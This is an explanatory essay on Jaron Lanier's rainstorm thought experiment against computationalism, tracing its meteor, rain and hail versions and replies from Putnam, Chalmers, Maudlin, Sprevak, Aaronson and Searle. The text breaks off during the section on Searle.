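# Lanier's Rainstorm Argument: Could Any Physical Process Be Read as Running a Mind?

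## How Lanier turns a storm into a mind

The rainstorm argument is a thought experiment by Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist best known for his early work on virtual reality. It challenges the idea that a mind is a kind of computer program. Lanier argues that if this idea is right, a rainstorm could be the program of your mind, because some possible computer would read the positions of the raindrops as exactly that program. Few people would call a rainstorm conscious, so anyone who expects the right software to be conscious needs to explain what the software has that the storm lacks.

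### Programs, automata and zombies

Lanier's argument targets computationalism, the view that having a mind, or being conscious, consists in carrying out the right computation. On this view, neurons can carry out that computation, and so could silicon chips or anything else that goes through the same steps.

A computer runs a program as a list of numbers, which have no meaning apart from the machine that runs them. The list 12, 5, 40 might instruct one computer to add the contents of memory cells 5 and 40, and another to light the dot in column 5, row 40 of a screen. Most computers could not run it and would crash.

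Theorists often replace real computers with a finite-state automaton, a simpler, abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for which state follows which, with or without inputs. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. A physical system *implements* an automaton when it really carries out the computation, and much of the quarrel over Lanier's storm is about what counts as really carrying it out.

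In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves just as a conscious person does but has no experience.

### From meteors to rain to hail

Lanier's argument first reached print because of zombies, imagined people who talk and act much as we do but feel nothing. In *Conversations with Zombies*, the philosopher Todd Moody (1994) imagined an Earth populated by them. He thought that zombies who grew up among us could pick up our talk about consciousness, but that a whole world of them would never have invented it. Their philosophy would therefore differ from ours, and they would not, for instance, puzzle over whether dreams are experiences.

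The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted part of a 1995 issue to replies to Moody, under the title "Zombie Earth". The contributors included Lanier and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of the kind of view Lanier dislikes. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) objected that Moody had broken his own definition, because zombies that behave exactly as we do will also puzzle aloud over their dreams and pains.

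In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, Lanier turned Moody's idea into a joke about Dennett. He wrote that a zombie differs from a person only in its philosophy, so the only detectable zombies are philosophers, and Dennett is obviously one. The joke runs through the whole essay and can mislead new readers, because by "zombies" Lanier mostly means computationalists. He calls people like himself "zagnets", after an imaginary object of Dennett's that is like a magnet in every way except for some ineffable difference.

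The storm in the 1995 essay is a meteor shower, not a rainstorm. Lanier reports there that he had tried the argument on a class at Dartmouth "a few years ago", which would put the first telling slightly before the "mid-1990s" date he gave later. The rainstorm appears in *Mindless Thought Experiments*, an undated essay on his website. In it he complains about a new Pentium machine and mentions Bob, a Microsoft program from 1995, in the past tense, which suggests he wrote it no earlier than 1995. It can hardly be later than 1998, because the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford discussed the rainstorm in their opinion column in AI Magazine's *Vol. 19 No. 4*, published on 15 December 1998.

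The latest version of the argument uses hail. Lanier presented it to general readers in June 2006 in *Jaron's World*, his column for *Discover* magazine, and mentioned that he and Dennett had been arguing over the idea for years.

### The argument, premise by premise

Lanier never numbers his steps, but the skeleton is the same in all three versions:

1. Someone could replace your neurons one at a time, and then move the replacements into software, and you would still be conscious at the end.
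2. It makes no difference what kind of computer runs the software.
3. Measuring a natural process gives a string of numbers, and a program is a string of numbers too.
4. Some possible computer reads the numbers from the storm as a program equivalent to your brain.
5. So the storm has as good a claim to be conscious as the software has.

Lanier does not vouch for the first two premises. He borrows them from his opponents to find out where they lead.

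The rainstorm essay uses an old thought experiment in which a brain's neurons are replaced one by one. A radio transceiver takes the place of each neuron and exchanges signals with a nearby computer, which simulates the missing cell. As more neurons are replaced, the simulated ones begin to signal to each other inside the computer, and the surgeon can throw the transceivers away. The 2006 column says that each neuron has about 7,000 connections to hook up and that there are between 100 and 200 billion neurons. At one second per neuron, Lanier estimates that the work would take tens of thousands of years, though the correct figure is between about 3,000 and 6,500 years. Because the replacement is so gradual, no single swap seems able to end consciousness, so it is hard to name the point at which consciousness would stop.

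Someone who thinks that consciousness needs living tissue can reject premise 1 and avoid the conclusion about the storm, but doing so also means rejecting computationalism. Lanier replies that this objection amounts to saying that original neurons contain some special essence.

To support premise 2, Lanier cites his students at Dartmouth, who agreed that they would feel the same rush at the sight of someone attractive if they ran on vacuum tubes or linked Lego blocks. He attributes their confidence to the Church–Turing hypothesis, which he describes as a limit on what any computer made of ordinary materials can do. But the hypothesis is about which problems a machine can solve, given enough time and memory, not what it would feel while solving them. Lanier partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that the hypothesis "trickles down" into a looser belief that all very large computers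 are practically equivalent. The rest of the support for the premise comes from computationalism, which he can fairly assume because he is addressing computationalists.

Premise 3 involves some choices, although it looks harmless. A sensor records where every raindrop is, or a set of flying laser scanners follows every hailstone, producing a long list of numbers. Whoever writes down the positions has to choose their order, because a storm has no first drop, as well as the units and how many decimal places to keep.

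The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Lanier points out that a string of numbers crashes only on the wrong machine, and that for any string one could in theory find many machines that run it, each as a different program. One machine would use the numbers from a meteor shower to do your taxes, and another would use the same numbers to work out racetrack odds. The 2006 column illustrates this with an imaginary Ultimate Computer Store, which stocks every possible design of computer below some very large number of logic gates (the elementary switches from which engineers build processors). You try the hailstorm data on one machine after another and keep each machine that runs it for a reasonable time without crashing. After a while you have a few million word processors, some remarkable video games and some tax software, all of them the same program on different hardware. Then you compare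 each machine with the computer that is running the copy of your brain, until you find a match.

Recognising a match is difficult because, as Lanier admits, no general method can establish what a large program will do, or even whether it will ever stop. He replies that you already faced this problem when checking that the software neurons were a good copy of your brain, and whatever check satisfied you then will also work for the hailstorm.

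It is harder to explain why a match should exist. In the rainstorm essay, Lanier argues that there are finitely many possible computers of any given size, and that your brain is finite too, at least if you accept premise 1. This guarantees that the search will end, but not that it will succeed, because the right computer may not be among them. For the search to succeed, Lanier has to allow very large computers, and in a 1995 footnote he grants that a big enough one could always do the job by looking up the answer. He would rather find a computer with no information about your brain built in beforehand, and he compares finding one to cracking an enormous cryptographic code. That comparison describes how hard the search would be, but leaves open whether such a computer exists.

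If the search succeeds, it would succeed for too many brains, because other machines would read the same drops as other people's brains. Lanier remarks that this would give an arbitrary bit of nature a very rich inner life.

The argument has a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion, because premises 1 and 2 are about software that is *running*, while premise 4 is about a storm that some computer *could* run. Nearly every objection Lanier then considers arises from this gap, and he responds by enlarging the storm, or measuring more of it, until the objection no longer applies.

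### How the storm grows

One objection is that the mind in the storm would be brief and isolated, since a meteor shower soon disperses and nothing outside it interacts with the supposed mind. Lanier tells the objector to gather more data. A larger shower and a computer that is even harder to design would give a program equivalent to your brain, its surroundings and other people's brains together. Still more data would cover a lifetime.

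Lanier thinks brevity depends on the observer. A Macintosh lasts a few years and responds at a speed that suits human eyes. He suggests that an observer who lived fast enough would miss the Macintosh and notice a computer that held together for a fraction of a second.

A more serious complaint is that the storm is only a program, and that if there is any thinking, the computer that reads it does the thinking. Lanier's response in 1995 was to put the computer into the storm as well. He imagines a search for a special machine, which he names Ralph. When somebody points Ralph at the meteor shower, the data run as a program that contains all the brains and their environment, along with an emulation of Ralph, which Lanier names Fred. (An emulation is a program that imitates another computer.) Fred's copy is incomplete and has no further Fred inside it, which avoids an endless series of Ralphs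 inside Ralphs. Two computers are now reading the same shower, and Lanier holds that on the empirical evidence they are equally good candidates for the real one. If you favour Ralph because a person built it, Lanier accuses you of vitalism, the old belief that living things contain some extra force.

Next, Lanier switches Ralph off. The meteors carry on as before, so Ralph was never a working part of the shower, and a program is the same whether or not anything reads it. He then asks why it should matter whether Ralph exists or is merely possible. The problem with this step is that Fred is an emulation and needs a host, so when Ralph is off, nothing is running Fred.

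Lanier seems to have felt some of this, because he leaves Ralph and Fred there and makes the point again with an ordinary disk. He imagines running a normal program that contains you, some other people and a shared world, saving a complete record of everything that happens on the same disk, and then taking the disk out. He asks whether the "you" on it is still having experiences. All the information is there. Running the program again would compute nothing new, and Lanier claims that copying the disk would perform the same function. He adds in a footnote that his opponents suddenly give up functionalism at this point, the doctrine that a state is mental because of what it does. They may not need to, because a computationalist can hold that a mind exists only while the program is running. Copying the record of a chess game is likewise different from playing the game again, even if the moves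 on paper are identical.

The rainstorm essay covers the same stage in a few lines. Lanier has the reader measure a larger storm and look for a new computer that treats the drops as both your brain and the machine that was reading your brain. This time he concedes that a problem remains, because the drops may only be equivalent to a computer that nobody ever turns on.

Lanier then uses a better sensor to record how all the drops move over a period of time, and searches for a computer that treats those motions as your brain changing from moment to moment. For as long as the match lasts, Lanier says, the raindrops are doing the same computation as your brain. The drops will not hold together for long, but no computer lasts forever. In the few minutes before the water reaches the ground, the storm might implement millions of minds, and a whole civilisation might rise and fall.

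One objection is that raindrops barely affect one another, while neurons work mainly by doing so. Lanier finally replaces the rain with a swarm of asteroids that pull on each other by gravity, and matches the motions within the swarm to your brain. He had put a version of this idea with meteors in a footnote in 1995, but in the rainstorm essay it is the climax. It answers the objection as stated, because the asteroids influence each other. But every asteroid pulls on every other one all the time, which is not how a brain is wired. Any resemblance between the two patterns of influence still has to come from how somebody pairs them up.

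Lanier considers two further ways to avoid this conclusion. The first is to say that a mind acts in the world and an asteroid swarm does not. He answers that this depends on the observer. Some aliens might see the asteroids acting and people doing nothing, and an intelligent bacterium might notice us only as slow storms moving through its environment. The second is to add a rule, for example that only the *smallest* physical system with the structure of a conscious program counts as conscious. Lanier replies that this rule would exclude you as well as the storm, because a brain is almost certainly not the smallest system with the structure of its own thoughts. He is right about that rule, but size is an odd criterion to choose, and he gives no comparable argument against rules about causes.

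The hailstorm column covers this much more briefly. It describes the storm as a program and, in a couple of sentences, matches the storm's motion to the activity of a brain. It omits Ralph, Fred and the asteroids.

### A program to read or a motion to match

Lanier's argument becomes a different one somewhere between the still raindrops and the moving ones, though he presents it as a single argument that he keeps extending.

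The argument first treats the storm as a program, which needs an interpreter, a computer such as Ralph that reads the record of the storm. Once the motion of the drops is treated as the computation itself, nobody has to run anything. The claim then requires only a mapping, a rule that assigns each physical state of the storm to a state of an abstract machine. For example, an automaton might go through the states A, B, A in three seconds while a storm passes through three arrangements of drops. If we assign A to the first arrangement, B to the second and A to the third, the storm's history matches the automaton's. A brain would need a far longer list of assignments, but of the same kind.

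The change is easy to miss because Lanier's wording stays the same. When he gets to the moving raindrops, he still talks of looking for a computer that treats the readings in a certain way, and in 2006 he uses the machines in the shopping cart for both purposes. The two arguments differ in whether the order of events in the storm is supposed to stand for the order of events in the brain. Whether the measurements cover a stretch of time doesn't distinguish them, because the meteor data of 1995 were trajectories from the beginning and Lanier still used them as a program.

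The two versions of the argument face different objections. If the storm is a program, the natural suspicion is that the interpreter does a great deal of the computing, and perhaps all of it, since it has to turn the positions of raindrops into a working mind. This objection doesn't apply to a bare mapping, which has no interpreter. The worry about the mapping is that it is too easy to make. Anyone who has the histories of both the storm and the brain can pair them off afterward. The pairing doesn't show what the storm would have done if a gust had moved one drop, whereas a neuron that had received a different signal would have responded differently. In 1988, seven years before Lanier's meteor shower, the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a proof that such mappings are easy to construct.

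## Putnam's proof and the demand for the right causal structure

In 1981, the philosopher William Lycan published an informal forerunner of Putnam's proof, a puzzle he got from Ian Hinckfuss about a clear plastic pail of spring water standing in the sun. Convection currents stir the water, bacteria breed in it, and far more happens among its molecules. With so much activity, the water might by chance go through the steps of a human being's program for a short time. The puzzle is whether the pail would then have thoughts and feelings.

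Putnam gave a method for constructing the match that Hinckfuss left to chance. His proof, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, is the best-known *triviality argument*, which holds that nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation, so we learn almost nothing from being told that a system computes. The philosopher David Chalmers defends computationalism against it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), where he sets out the proof, criticizes it, repairs it, and then criticizes the repaired version.

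### Six snapshots of a storm

The proof concerns automata without inputs, whose rules say only which state follows which. Take six snapshots of a storm, one second apart, and call the arrangements of drops r1 to r6. Then write labels under them:

| Snapshot | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mapping | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Second mapping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

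Under the first mapping, the storm is in state A whenever its drops are in arrangement r1 or r4, and it behaves as a machine that cycles through A, B and C. Under the second, it behaves as a machine that alternates between 0 and 1. The two machines differ only in their labels.

The recipe needs all six arrangements to be different. If r1 and r2 were identical, one arrangement would have to stand for both A and B. Putnam ensures that the arrangements differ by considering only open systems, which are exposed to outside influences such as light and gravity. Some of these influences act as natural clocks, so the system is never in the same total state twice. His example is a system that goes through seven one-minute stages from 12:00 to 12:07, matched to a machine that runs ABABABA. Each stage covers all the physical states the system passes through in that minute, but the method is otherwise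 the same as with snapshots.

With this method, Lanier would not need to search a store full of computers to match the moving storm to a brain.

A natural complaint is that "r1 or r4" is not a real physical state, only two unrelated arrangements under one name. But ordinary computers have states like this too. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that a single state of a PC may consist of any of several different electrical signals in different places. Chalmers also sets this complaint aside, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

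### What the storm would have done

Chalmers objects that the table describes a single run, while an automaton is a set of rules. To implement it, a system must obey every rule reliably. Whenever the system is in a state that stands for A, however it got there, it must go on to a state that stands for B. This is called the counterfactual condition because it also covers the transitions the system would have made from states that did not occur.

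One way the storm fails is that a gust after r1 could have blown the drops into an arrangement that has no label. Putnam tried to show that each stage causes the next by arguing that a perfect calculator could work out the storm's future from its present state and the conditions at its boundary from then on. Chalmers replies that this gives the calculator too much information, because the later boundary conditions already include any gust.

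Second, the table covers only the states that the run visits. Suppose the cycling machine has a fourth state, D, and a rule that A follows D. The machine's history is still ABCABC, so the storm still matches it. But no arrangement of drops stands for D, and nothing about the storm makes it true that D would lead to A.

The storm reproduces a *trace*, the list of states that a machine goes through on one occasion. A videotape of someone's life would do the same, and Chalmers denies that the tape would think. The same applies to Lanier's moving rainstorm, because he has matched only a trace to the brain.

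### A watch, a dial and a memory

Chalmers found a way around this answer, which many philosophers had for some years thought complete. He showed that a system meets the counterfactual condition for every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock and a dial. The clock goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it. The dial can be set to any of many positions and stays where it is set.

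Suppose someone drops a sturdy watch and a small dial into the storm. Write [3,1] for the third tick with the dial at position 1. The mapping now ignores the rain:

- With the dial at 1, the states [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and [4,1] stand for A, B, C and A, and so on.
- With the dial at 2, the states [1,2], [2,2], [3,2] and [4,2] stand for D, A, B and C, and so on.

A gust of wind no longer disrupts the sequence of states, because the watch keeps ticking. The unvisited state D also has a physical counterpart, and if the dial had started at 2, the system would have gone from D to A, as the rule requires. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial. The clock must keep entering new states, but Chalmers thinks most continuous systems probably contain such a clock.

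He takes this result to show that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds. Their states form one or a few lines, each ending in a loop, and never branch, whereas a person's states branch because what you think next depends on what you see and hear.

Adding inputs makes the mapping much harder. A turnstile's next state depends on whether it receives a coin or a push, whereas the watch ticks the same way after either. Putnam accepted that we cannot label inputs and outputs as freely as inner states. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that a system with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour.

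Even this weaker claim would be awkward for computationalists, who usually hold that two systems can behave alike but differ in mind because they work differently inside. Chalmers shows that the claim is nearly true. It holds if the system has a dial and an *input memory*, a part that ends up in a different state for every possible series of inputs. With these added, a device that answers 0 to everything would also implement a machine that tests each number for primeness and then answers 0 regardless. Likewise, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental life, provided that each carried a dial and a video camera.

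A storm does not hold conversations, so requiring the right behaviour rules out the simplest version of Lanier's case. It doesn't rule out the larger storm that he matched to a brain together with its surroundings and other people. That whole world receives nothing from outside, so it can be described as an automaton without inputs, and the watch and the dial are enough to implement it. To rule out the larger storm, computationalists have to look at how its parts affect one another.

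### Machines with separate parts

Chalmers introduced the *combinatorial-state automaton* for this purpose. Its state is a list of values, one for each part, and its rules determine each part's next value from the present values of the others. A system implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions would affect one another as the rules require, whatever combination of values they had.

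A machine with two cells, each holding 0 or 1, is enough to show the difference. At each step, the left cell takes the old value of the right cell, and the right cell takes the opposite of the old value of the left. Starting from 00, the machine goes to 01, 11, 10 and back to 00. We can map it onto a storm by having the left half of the storm stand for the left cell and the right half for the right cell. One run is still easy to match, because over four snapshots we can label the arrangements on the left 0, 0, 1, 1 and those on the right 0, 1, 1, 0.

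Suppose that the left half had been as it was in the first snapshot while the right half was as it was in the third. These are labeled 0 and 1, so the rule requires the left cell to change to 1. But the rain on the left would have fallen much as it did before, into the arrangement of the second snapshot, which is labeled 0, so the mapping fails. With a computation of billions of interacting parts, the mapping would have far more chances to fail.

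Putting a watch in each half doesn't help, since neither watch would respond to the other half. A trick mapping can succeed only if every part keeps a record of the past states of *all* the parts. Chalmers calculates that with three parts, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. With as many parts as a mind would need, the system would become larger than the universe within a fraction of a second of brain time.

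Such a system would still count as an implementation under his definition. He thinks it should not, and suggests also requiring that a single uniform mechanism produce each transition, but he leaves the details open. The definition as it stands is therefore a test for systems that could physically exist.

Lanier's asteroid swarm would not pass this test through gravity alone. If one asteroid had been somewhere else, the others would have shifted by amounts that depend on mass and distance. The brain's rules might instead require one distant asteroid to change course sharply while its neighbours carried on as before. Matching the swarm's motion to a brain over one period gives no reason to expect the swarm to respond that way.

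### Lanier's two replies

Lanier has two answers to people who ask for more than a matching history. The first, in a 1995 footnote, addresses critics who say that a real computer's behavior need not be known in advance, while that of his constructed computers must be. Lanier replies that these critics credit deterministic machines with a mystical kind of free will.

This does not undermine the counterfactual condition. A pocket calculator has no free will, and when you press 2 + 2, its circuits determine what it shows. But those circuits are built so that it would have shown 12 if you had pressed 5 + 7, and the storm has no comparable structure.

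His second answer, that any rule strict enough to exclude storms will also exclude brains, relied on a rule about size, which Chalmers's definition does not contain. A brain can meet the definition because its neurons would have responded differently to different signals. Implementing many other automata at the same time would not disqualify it.

In another footnote, Lanier argues against the idea that a computer is whatever machine *best* describes some piece of the world. Somebody has to choose the piece, he says, and finding the best machine would mean comparing an unlimited number of candidates. Chalmers's definition avoids this problem too because it doesn't rank machines.

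Lanier has a fair complaint about counting minds. He asks why, if your brain is conscious, the larger object made up of your brain and the plate of pasta you are eating isn't conscious too. A mapping can ignore the pasta, so Chalmers's definition doesn't clearly rule out the larger object. Computationalists need some way to avoid counting you twice. But this puzzle starts with a brain that already has the right structure, and it doesn't show that a storm has that structure.

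### Machinery that never moves

A more serious objection is that the counterfactual condition makes your present experience depend on things that never happen. Maudlin develops this objection in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) by designing a machine that runs a given program with as little physical activity as possible.

Maudlin begins with an ordinary machine, Klara, which stores its data in a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He supposes that Klara has a toothache when it runs a certain program on certain data. A computationalist would have to accept that some program could produce one. Maudlin then rearranges the troughs so that Klara visits them in order from left to right, using pipes to link pairs of troughs wherever the program returns to the same data.

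He then builds a second machine, Olympia. Its main part is an arm that travels along the row, filling and emptying the right troughs at the right moments. The arm makes the same changes to the data as Klara, but its movement doesn't depend on what the troughs contain, so nobody would call that movement an interesting computation.

Maudlin adds the missing counterfactuals. Beside each trough he places a copy of Klara, with a block of wood jamming its gears at the stage the program should have reached. A chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the water level were wrong for that stage of the program, the float would move and pull out the block, and that copy would take over. So Olympia would respond correctly to any data. But on the original data no float moves, so every copy of Klara stands still.

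A computationalist has to say that Olympia has the toothache when the copies are connected but that the arm without them does not, even though the physical activity is the same in both cases. Maudlin then imagines the chains rusting until they would snap if a float pulled on them. No float ever does, but the counterfactuals are now false, so on the computationalist's view the toothache should suddenly stop. He finds this incredible because he thinks that what someone feels at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time.

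Maudlin argues that the weakened chains do not change the physical activity, and he compares the case to a pinball table. Removing pins that the ball never comes near changes what *would* have happened to a ball on another path, but the actual ball rolls exactly as before.

Lanier's disk of recorded experiences raised a similar doubt, but a computationalist could answer that a mind exists only while the program is running. Maudlin's version is stronger because it rules out that answer, since Olympia's arm moves and changes the data just as the program requires.

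This does not strengthen the case for the storm having a mind, though. Maudlin leaves open that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, and that having the right program might be *necessary* for consciousness. He proposes that the active causal links between the parts matter too, not only the links that would come into play if things went differently. Falling raindrops have hardly any active links between them.

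Computationalists have given different answers. *Conscious Computations*, a reply to Maudlin, argues that he confuses an algorithm with the computations a system actually performs. Chalmers grants that the argument raises interesting questions and says it needs separate treatment. One could also accept that unused machinery matters to experience, but this is hard to reconcile with the story of replacing neurons one by one, which persuades people because they cannot see how a change that leaves the brain's activity intact could affect what it feels.

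Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, argues instead that counterfactuals are irrelevant. He gives up Putnam's thesis that every open system implements every automaton, and claims only that every open system reproduces the trace of a given program running on a given input. He concludes that no functional account can explain feelings. If Bishop is right about counterfactuals, a computationalist who thinks reproducing a trace is enough for a mind must count the storm as running one, unless they add some other condition, such as Maudlin's active causal links.

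### Are separate parts enough?

Sprevak doubts that Chalmers's definition excludes the storm even if counterfactuals count. He points out that any list of values can be encoded as a single number. For example, the list (1, 2) becomes 2^1 × 3^2, or 18, and no other list of positive whole numbers gives the same result. Each combinatorial-state automaton therefore has a counterpart without parts, and Putnam's method works on that counterpart. The method fails if the parts must also be physically independent, which Chalmers spells out as occupying separate regions of space.

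That requirement excludes some real computers. Different radio signals can carry different values through the same place, and a PC can move a value from one part of its memory to another during a calculation. Chalmers acknowledges the problem of moving data and suggests a looser kind of independence might be enough.

Sprevak also argues that separate regions are too easy to find. If we divide a storm into neighbouring regions, each is an open system, so by Putnam's method each can stand for any automaton without inputs. If we then treat whatever happens at the borders as signals between the regions, again with labels of our choosing, the storm as a whole seems to implement a machine with separate parts.

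This works for a single run, as in the earlier example of the storm's two halves. It is harder to make the mapping hold for all the combinations that did not occur. Sprevak writes that adding this is "not hard", but he doesn't work it out, and Chalmers found that the records needed for this step would be too large for the universe to hold. Sprevak has shown that "separate regions" is a poor definition of independence, but without that construction he has not shown that an ordinary storm passes the full test.

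He agrees with Chalmers that independent parts are probably the key, and thinks their independence has to do with what they *represent*. But a part may represent something only because somebody uses it that way. If so, computation could not explain minds without already assuming them.

Two later responses do not deny that the storm computes. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, allows that even a pail of water implements the program of a mind, but denies that this gives it a mind. A mind also needs abilities such as using language and making plans, and the pail has no such abilities to explain. This answers Putnam by giving up the form of computationalism that Lanier attacks. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if everything computes everything, saying that a system runs a particular program can still be informative once the context fixes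 a way of regarding the system as a computer. That may be enough for an engineer, but whether someone has a toothache does not seem to depend on how anyone regards them.

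## Whether the storm or its reader does the computing

Chalmers's conditions apply to a storm whose own motion is supposed to be the computation. In the earlier form of Lanier's argument, the storm is only a program, and an interpreter, which Lanier calls Ralph, reads it from the positions of the drops and runs it. A simpler objection to that version is that if a mind appears at all, it is in the interpreter.

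### A table with one row

The search through Lanier's finite list of computers has to end, but it may end without a match.

A machine built around a lookup table, a list of which output goes with which input, is guaranteed to "read" the storm as your brain. Suppose the storm data are the eight bits 01101100 and the program equivalent to your brain is 10110001. (The real strings would be enormously longer.) The table needs only one row, which tells the machine to run 10110001 when it receives 01101100. But the whole program was in the machine before it received the storm data. The data serve only as a password, and a shopping list would work just as well if we changed the input in the table to match it.

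Lanier acknowledges that a lookup table "feels like cheating", so he proposes searching only for a machine with no advance knowledge of your brain built into it. He says anyone who doubts that such a search could succeed in theory will have to join the physicist Roger Penrose in looking for a quantum ingredient in the brain that would put it beyond the search's reach.

The remedy doesn't use your brain to design each machine, but it still needs your brain to choose among them. Lanier's shopper recognises the right machine by comparing each one with a running copy of your brain. Without that copy, the shopper would have no reason to stop at one machine rather than another.

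### Counting the bits

There are 256 possible eight-bit programs. Suppose that each machine in the store turns the storm data into one of them, effectively at random. The example depends on this assumption, which is reasonable if the storm and your brain are unrelated. Each machine then has a 1 in 256 chance of producing the program you want, so finding it takes 256 tries on average. A store with 256 machines would lack the right one about 37% of the time, and a store with 1,000 would lack it about 2% of the time.

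Suppose machine number 183 works. A friend with the same storm data and catalogue wants to run the program too, so you send the number, which is 10110111 in binary. It is eight bits long, the same length as the program itself, so using the storm hasn't shortened the message. If your friend lost the data and measured another storm, you would have to send a different number of about the same length.

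Each extra bit in the program doubles the search and adds one bit to the catalogue number. Lanier's figures of at least 100 billion neurons and about 7,000 connections each give 700 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, the number of tries would have about 210 trillion digits. Lanier jokes that the universe probably wouldn't support life long enough for you to make a purchase. He can ignore that limit in a thought experiment, but the length of the catalogue number still matters because it measures how much of the program the choice of machine has to supply, which is all of it when the storm is unrelated.

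Several programs may be equivalent to your brain, which would make Lanier's search shorter. If 16 of the 256 would do, the search takes about 16 tries and the catalogue number shrinks to about four bits. But four bits are also enough to pick out a suitable program from any other random list, so the storm still contributes nothing.

His comparison with cracking a code helps show the error. Suppose a codebreaker finds a 128-bit key that turns a million bits of gibberish into a readable letter. The letter must have been in the gibberish, because there are far too few 128-bit keys for one to produce it by luck. But if the key is as long as the message, some key will turn any gibberish into any letter of the same length, and you learn nothing about the gibberish by finding it. Lanier's storm is like the gibberish with the long key. If a machine with a very short catalogue number turned a storm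 into your brain's program, we would have to ask how the program came to be recorded in the rain, and we could no longer assume that the two were unrelated.

The machine does not necessarily contain the program any more than the storm does. It could work by flipping the first, second, fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth bits of whatever it receives, which turns 01101100 into 10110001. An engineer who took apart only the machine would learn nothing about your program, and neither would someone who had only the storm data. The two differ in their history, because the storm fell independently of your brain, and somebody then chose the machine to turn the storm data into your program.

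### One storm, many machines

So far this concerns where the program came from, not where the computing happens. In an ordinary laptop, too, the processor does the computing while the program sits in storage, but the same processor can run a word processor or a chess game depending on the program. In the Ultimate Computer Store, the storm data stay the same while the machines vary. Lanier describes his thought experiment as changing the design of the computer instead of the program. Whatever makes one machine do your taxes and another think your thoughts must therefore be in the design.

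A computationalist can accept the result of this search. If someone built the machine it found and ran it on the weather record, the resulting system would carry out your brain's computation, and a computationalist should call that system conscious. The storm would only have supplied data, so it would be no more conscious than a disk that stores a program.

Lanier answers that switching off the interpreter leaves the storm exactly as it was. He allows in a footnote that switching off the measuring instruments might disturb the meteors, but says that switching off the computer that runs the data would not. He is right, but this counts against him. A compact disc is also unchanged when someone switches off the player, yet the music stops. If nothing in the storm changes when the interpreter starts or stops, then whatever does start and stop is outside the storm.

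Lanier wants to draw the opposite conclusion, that a merely hypothetical interpreter would do as well as a real one. But then your mind would exist even without the storm, because the possible interpreters include lookup tables that read a single raindrop, or a blank page, as your brain. Lanier objects to nearly the same result in a reply some opponents might give, that computers are mathematical objects whose existence nobody needs to confirm by observation. He complains that all possible computers would then always exist, and this complaint applies equally to his own hypothetical interpreter.

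### A prize for silliness

In *The Simon Newcomb Awards*, the AI researchers Hayes and Ford (1995) announced a yearly prize for the silliest published arguments against AI. They named it after an astronomer who argued, shortly before the Wright brothers flew, that flying machines were impractical. The first year's four winners included Penrose and the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, and Dreyfus's award was for lifetime achievement.

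But calling an argument silly doesn't identify its mistake. Computer science has a way to measure how much work an interpreter does.

### Chess by waterfall

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall could play chess. He works on computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. To get a move from a waterfall, somebody has to translate the board position into some fact about the water, let the water fall, and translate the result back into a move.

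Computer scientists call a translation from one problem to another a reduction. A reduction is only informative if translating is easier than solving the original problem. Otherwise a boy could work out that 23 × 17 is 391, write 391 on the glass next to his goldfish, read the number off, and claim that the fish had done the multiplication.

Aaronson's test is to remove the waterfall. He conjectures that for any program that plays chess by consulting a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without one, using about the same time and memory. If he is right, the translation did all the computing. By contrast, someone who types positions into a real chess computer and copies out its replies does very little of the computing, and would play much worse alone. Whether the waterfall saves any computing is also a matter of fact, however anyone describes the water.

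The test fits Lanier's interpreter well. After extracting your brain's program from the storm data, the interpreter still has to run it, and the storm doesn't shorten any of the steps.

As it stands, the test is about whether a waterfall would be useful for computing, so failing it can't show by itself that something has no mind. If a fault scrambled an adding machine's display, decoding the answer could take longer than doing the sum by hand, yet the machine would still be adding inside. A person who is awake but completely paralysed can't help a chess player, but still has a mind. To rule out a mind, a computationalist has to add that a mind belongs to whatever system does the computational work. That is a natural view for a computationalist, but complexity theory doesn't establish it, and Aaronson warns at the start that he isn't claiming to "dissolve" such problems.

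Aaronson also mentions fully homomorphic encryption, which makes it harder to judge a computation by its appearance. The technique, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them. The output is gibberish to whoever runs the computer, but a person with the key can read it. Aaronson asks what this implies for debates about the meaning of computations, but leaves the question to others.

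If a program equivalent to your brain ran in encrypted form, its states would look as meaningless from outside as the positions of raindrops. But the key would be tiny compared with the whole computation, and decrypting the result would take far less work than producing it. So Lanier is right that a computation can be unrecognisable, but it doesn't follow that a storm is computing.

Aaronson's test is weaker against the moving storm, where a bare mapping replaces the interpreter. Someone who believes in the mapping can say that it exists whether or not anyone writes it down, so the effort of writing it is irrelevant. Chalmers responded by defining implementation more strictly, but Searle thinks no definition will be strict enough.

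### The wall behind Searle's back

Searle is best known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he presents a separate argument that he says he should have seen ten years earlier.

Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine, which writes and erases 0s and 1s. A home computer contains no literal 0s or 1s, only something that people treat as 0s and 1s, such as voltages of 4 and 7 volts. Writers on the subject say that cats, mice and cheese would also work, as would trained pigeons. Searle contrasts this with a carburettor, which nobody says you can make out of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect.

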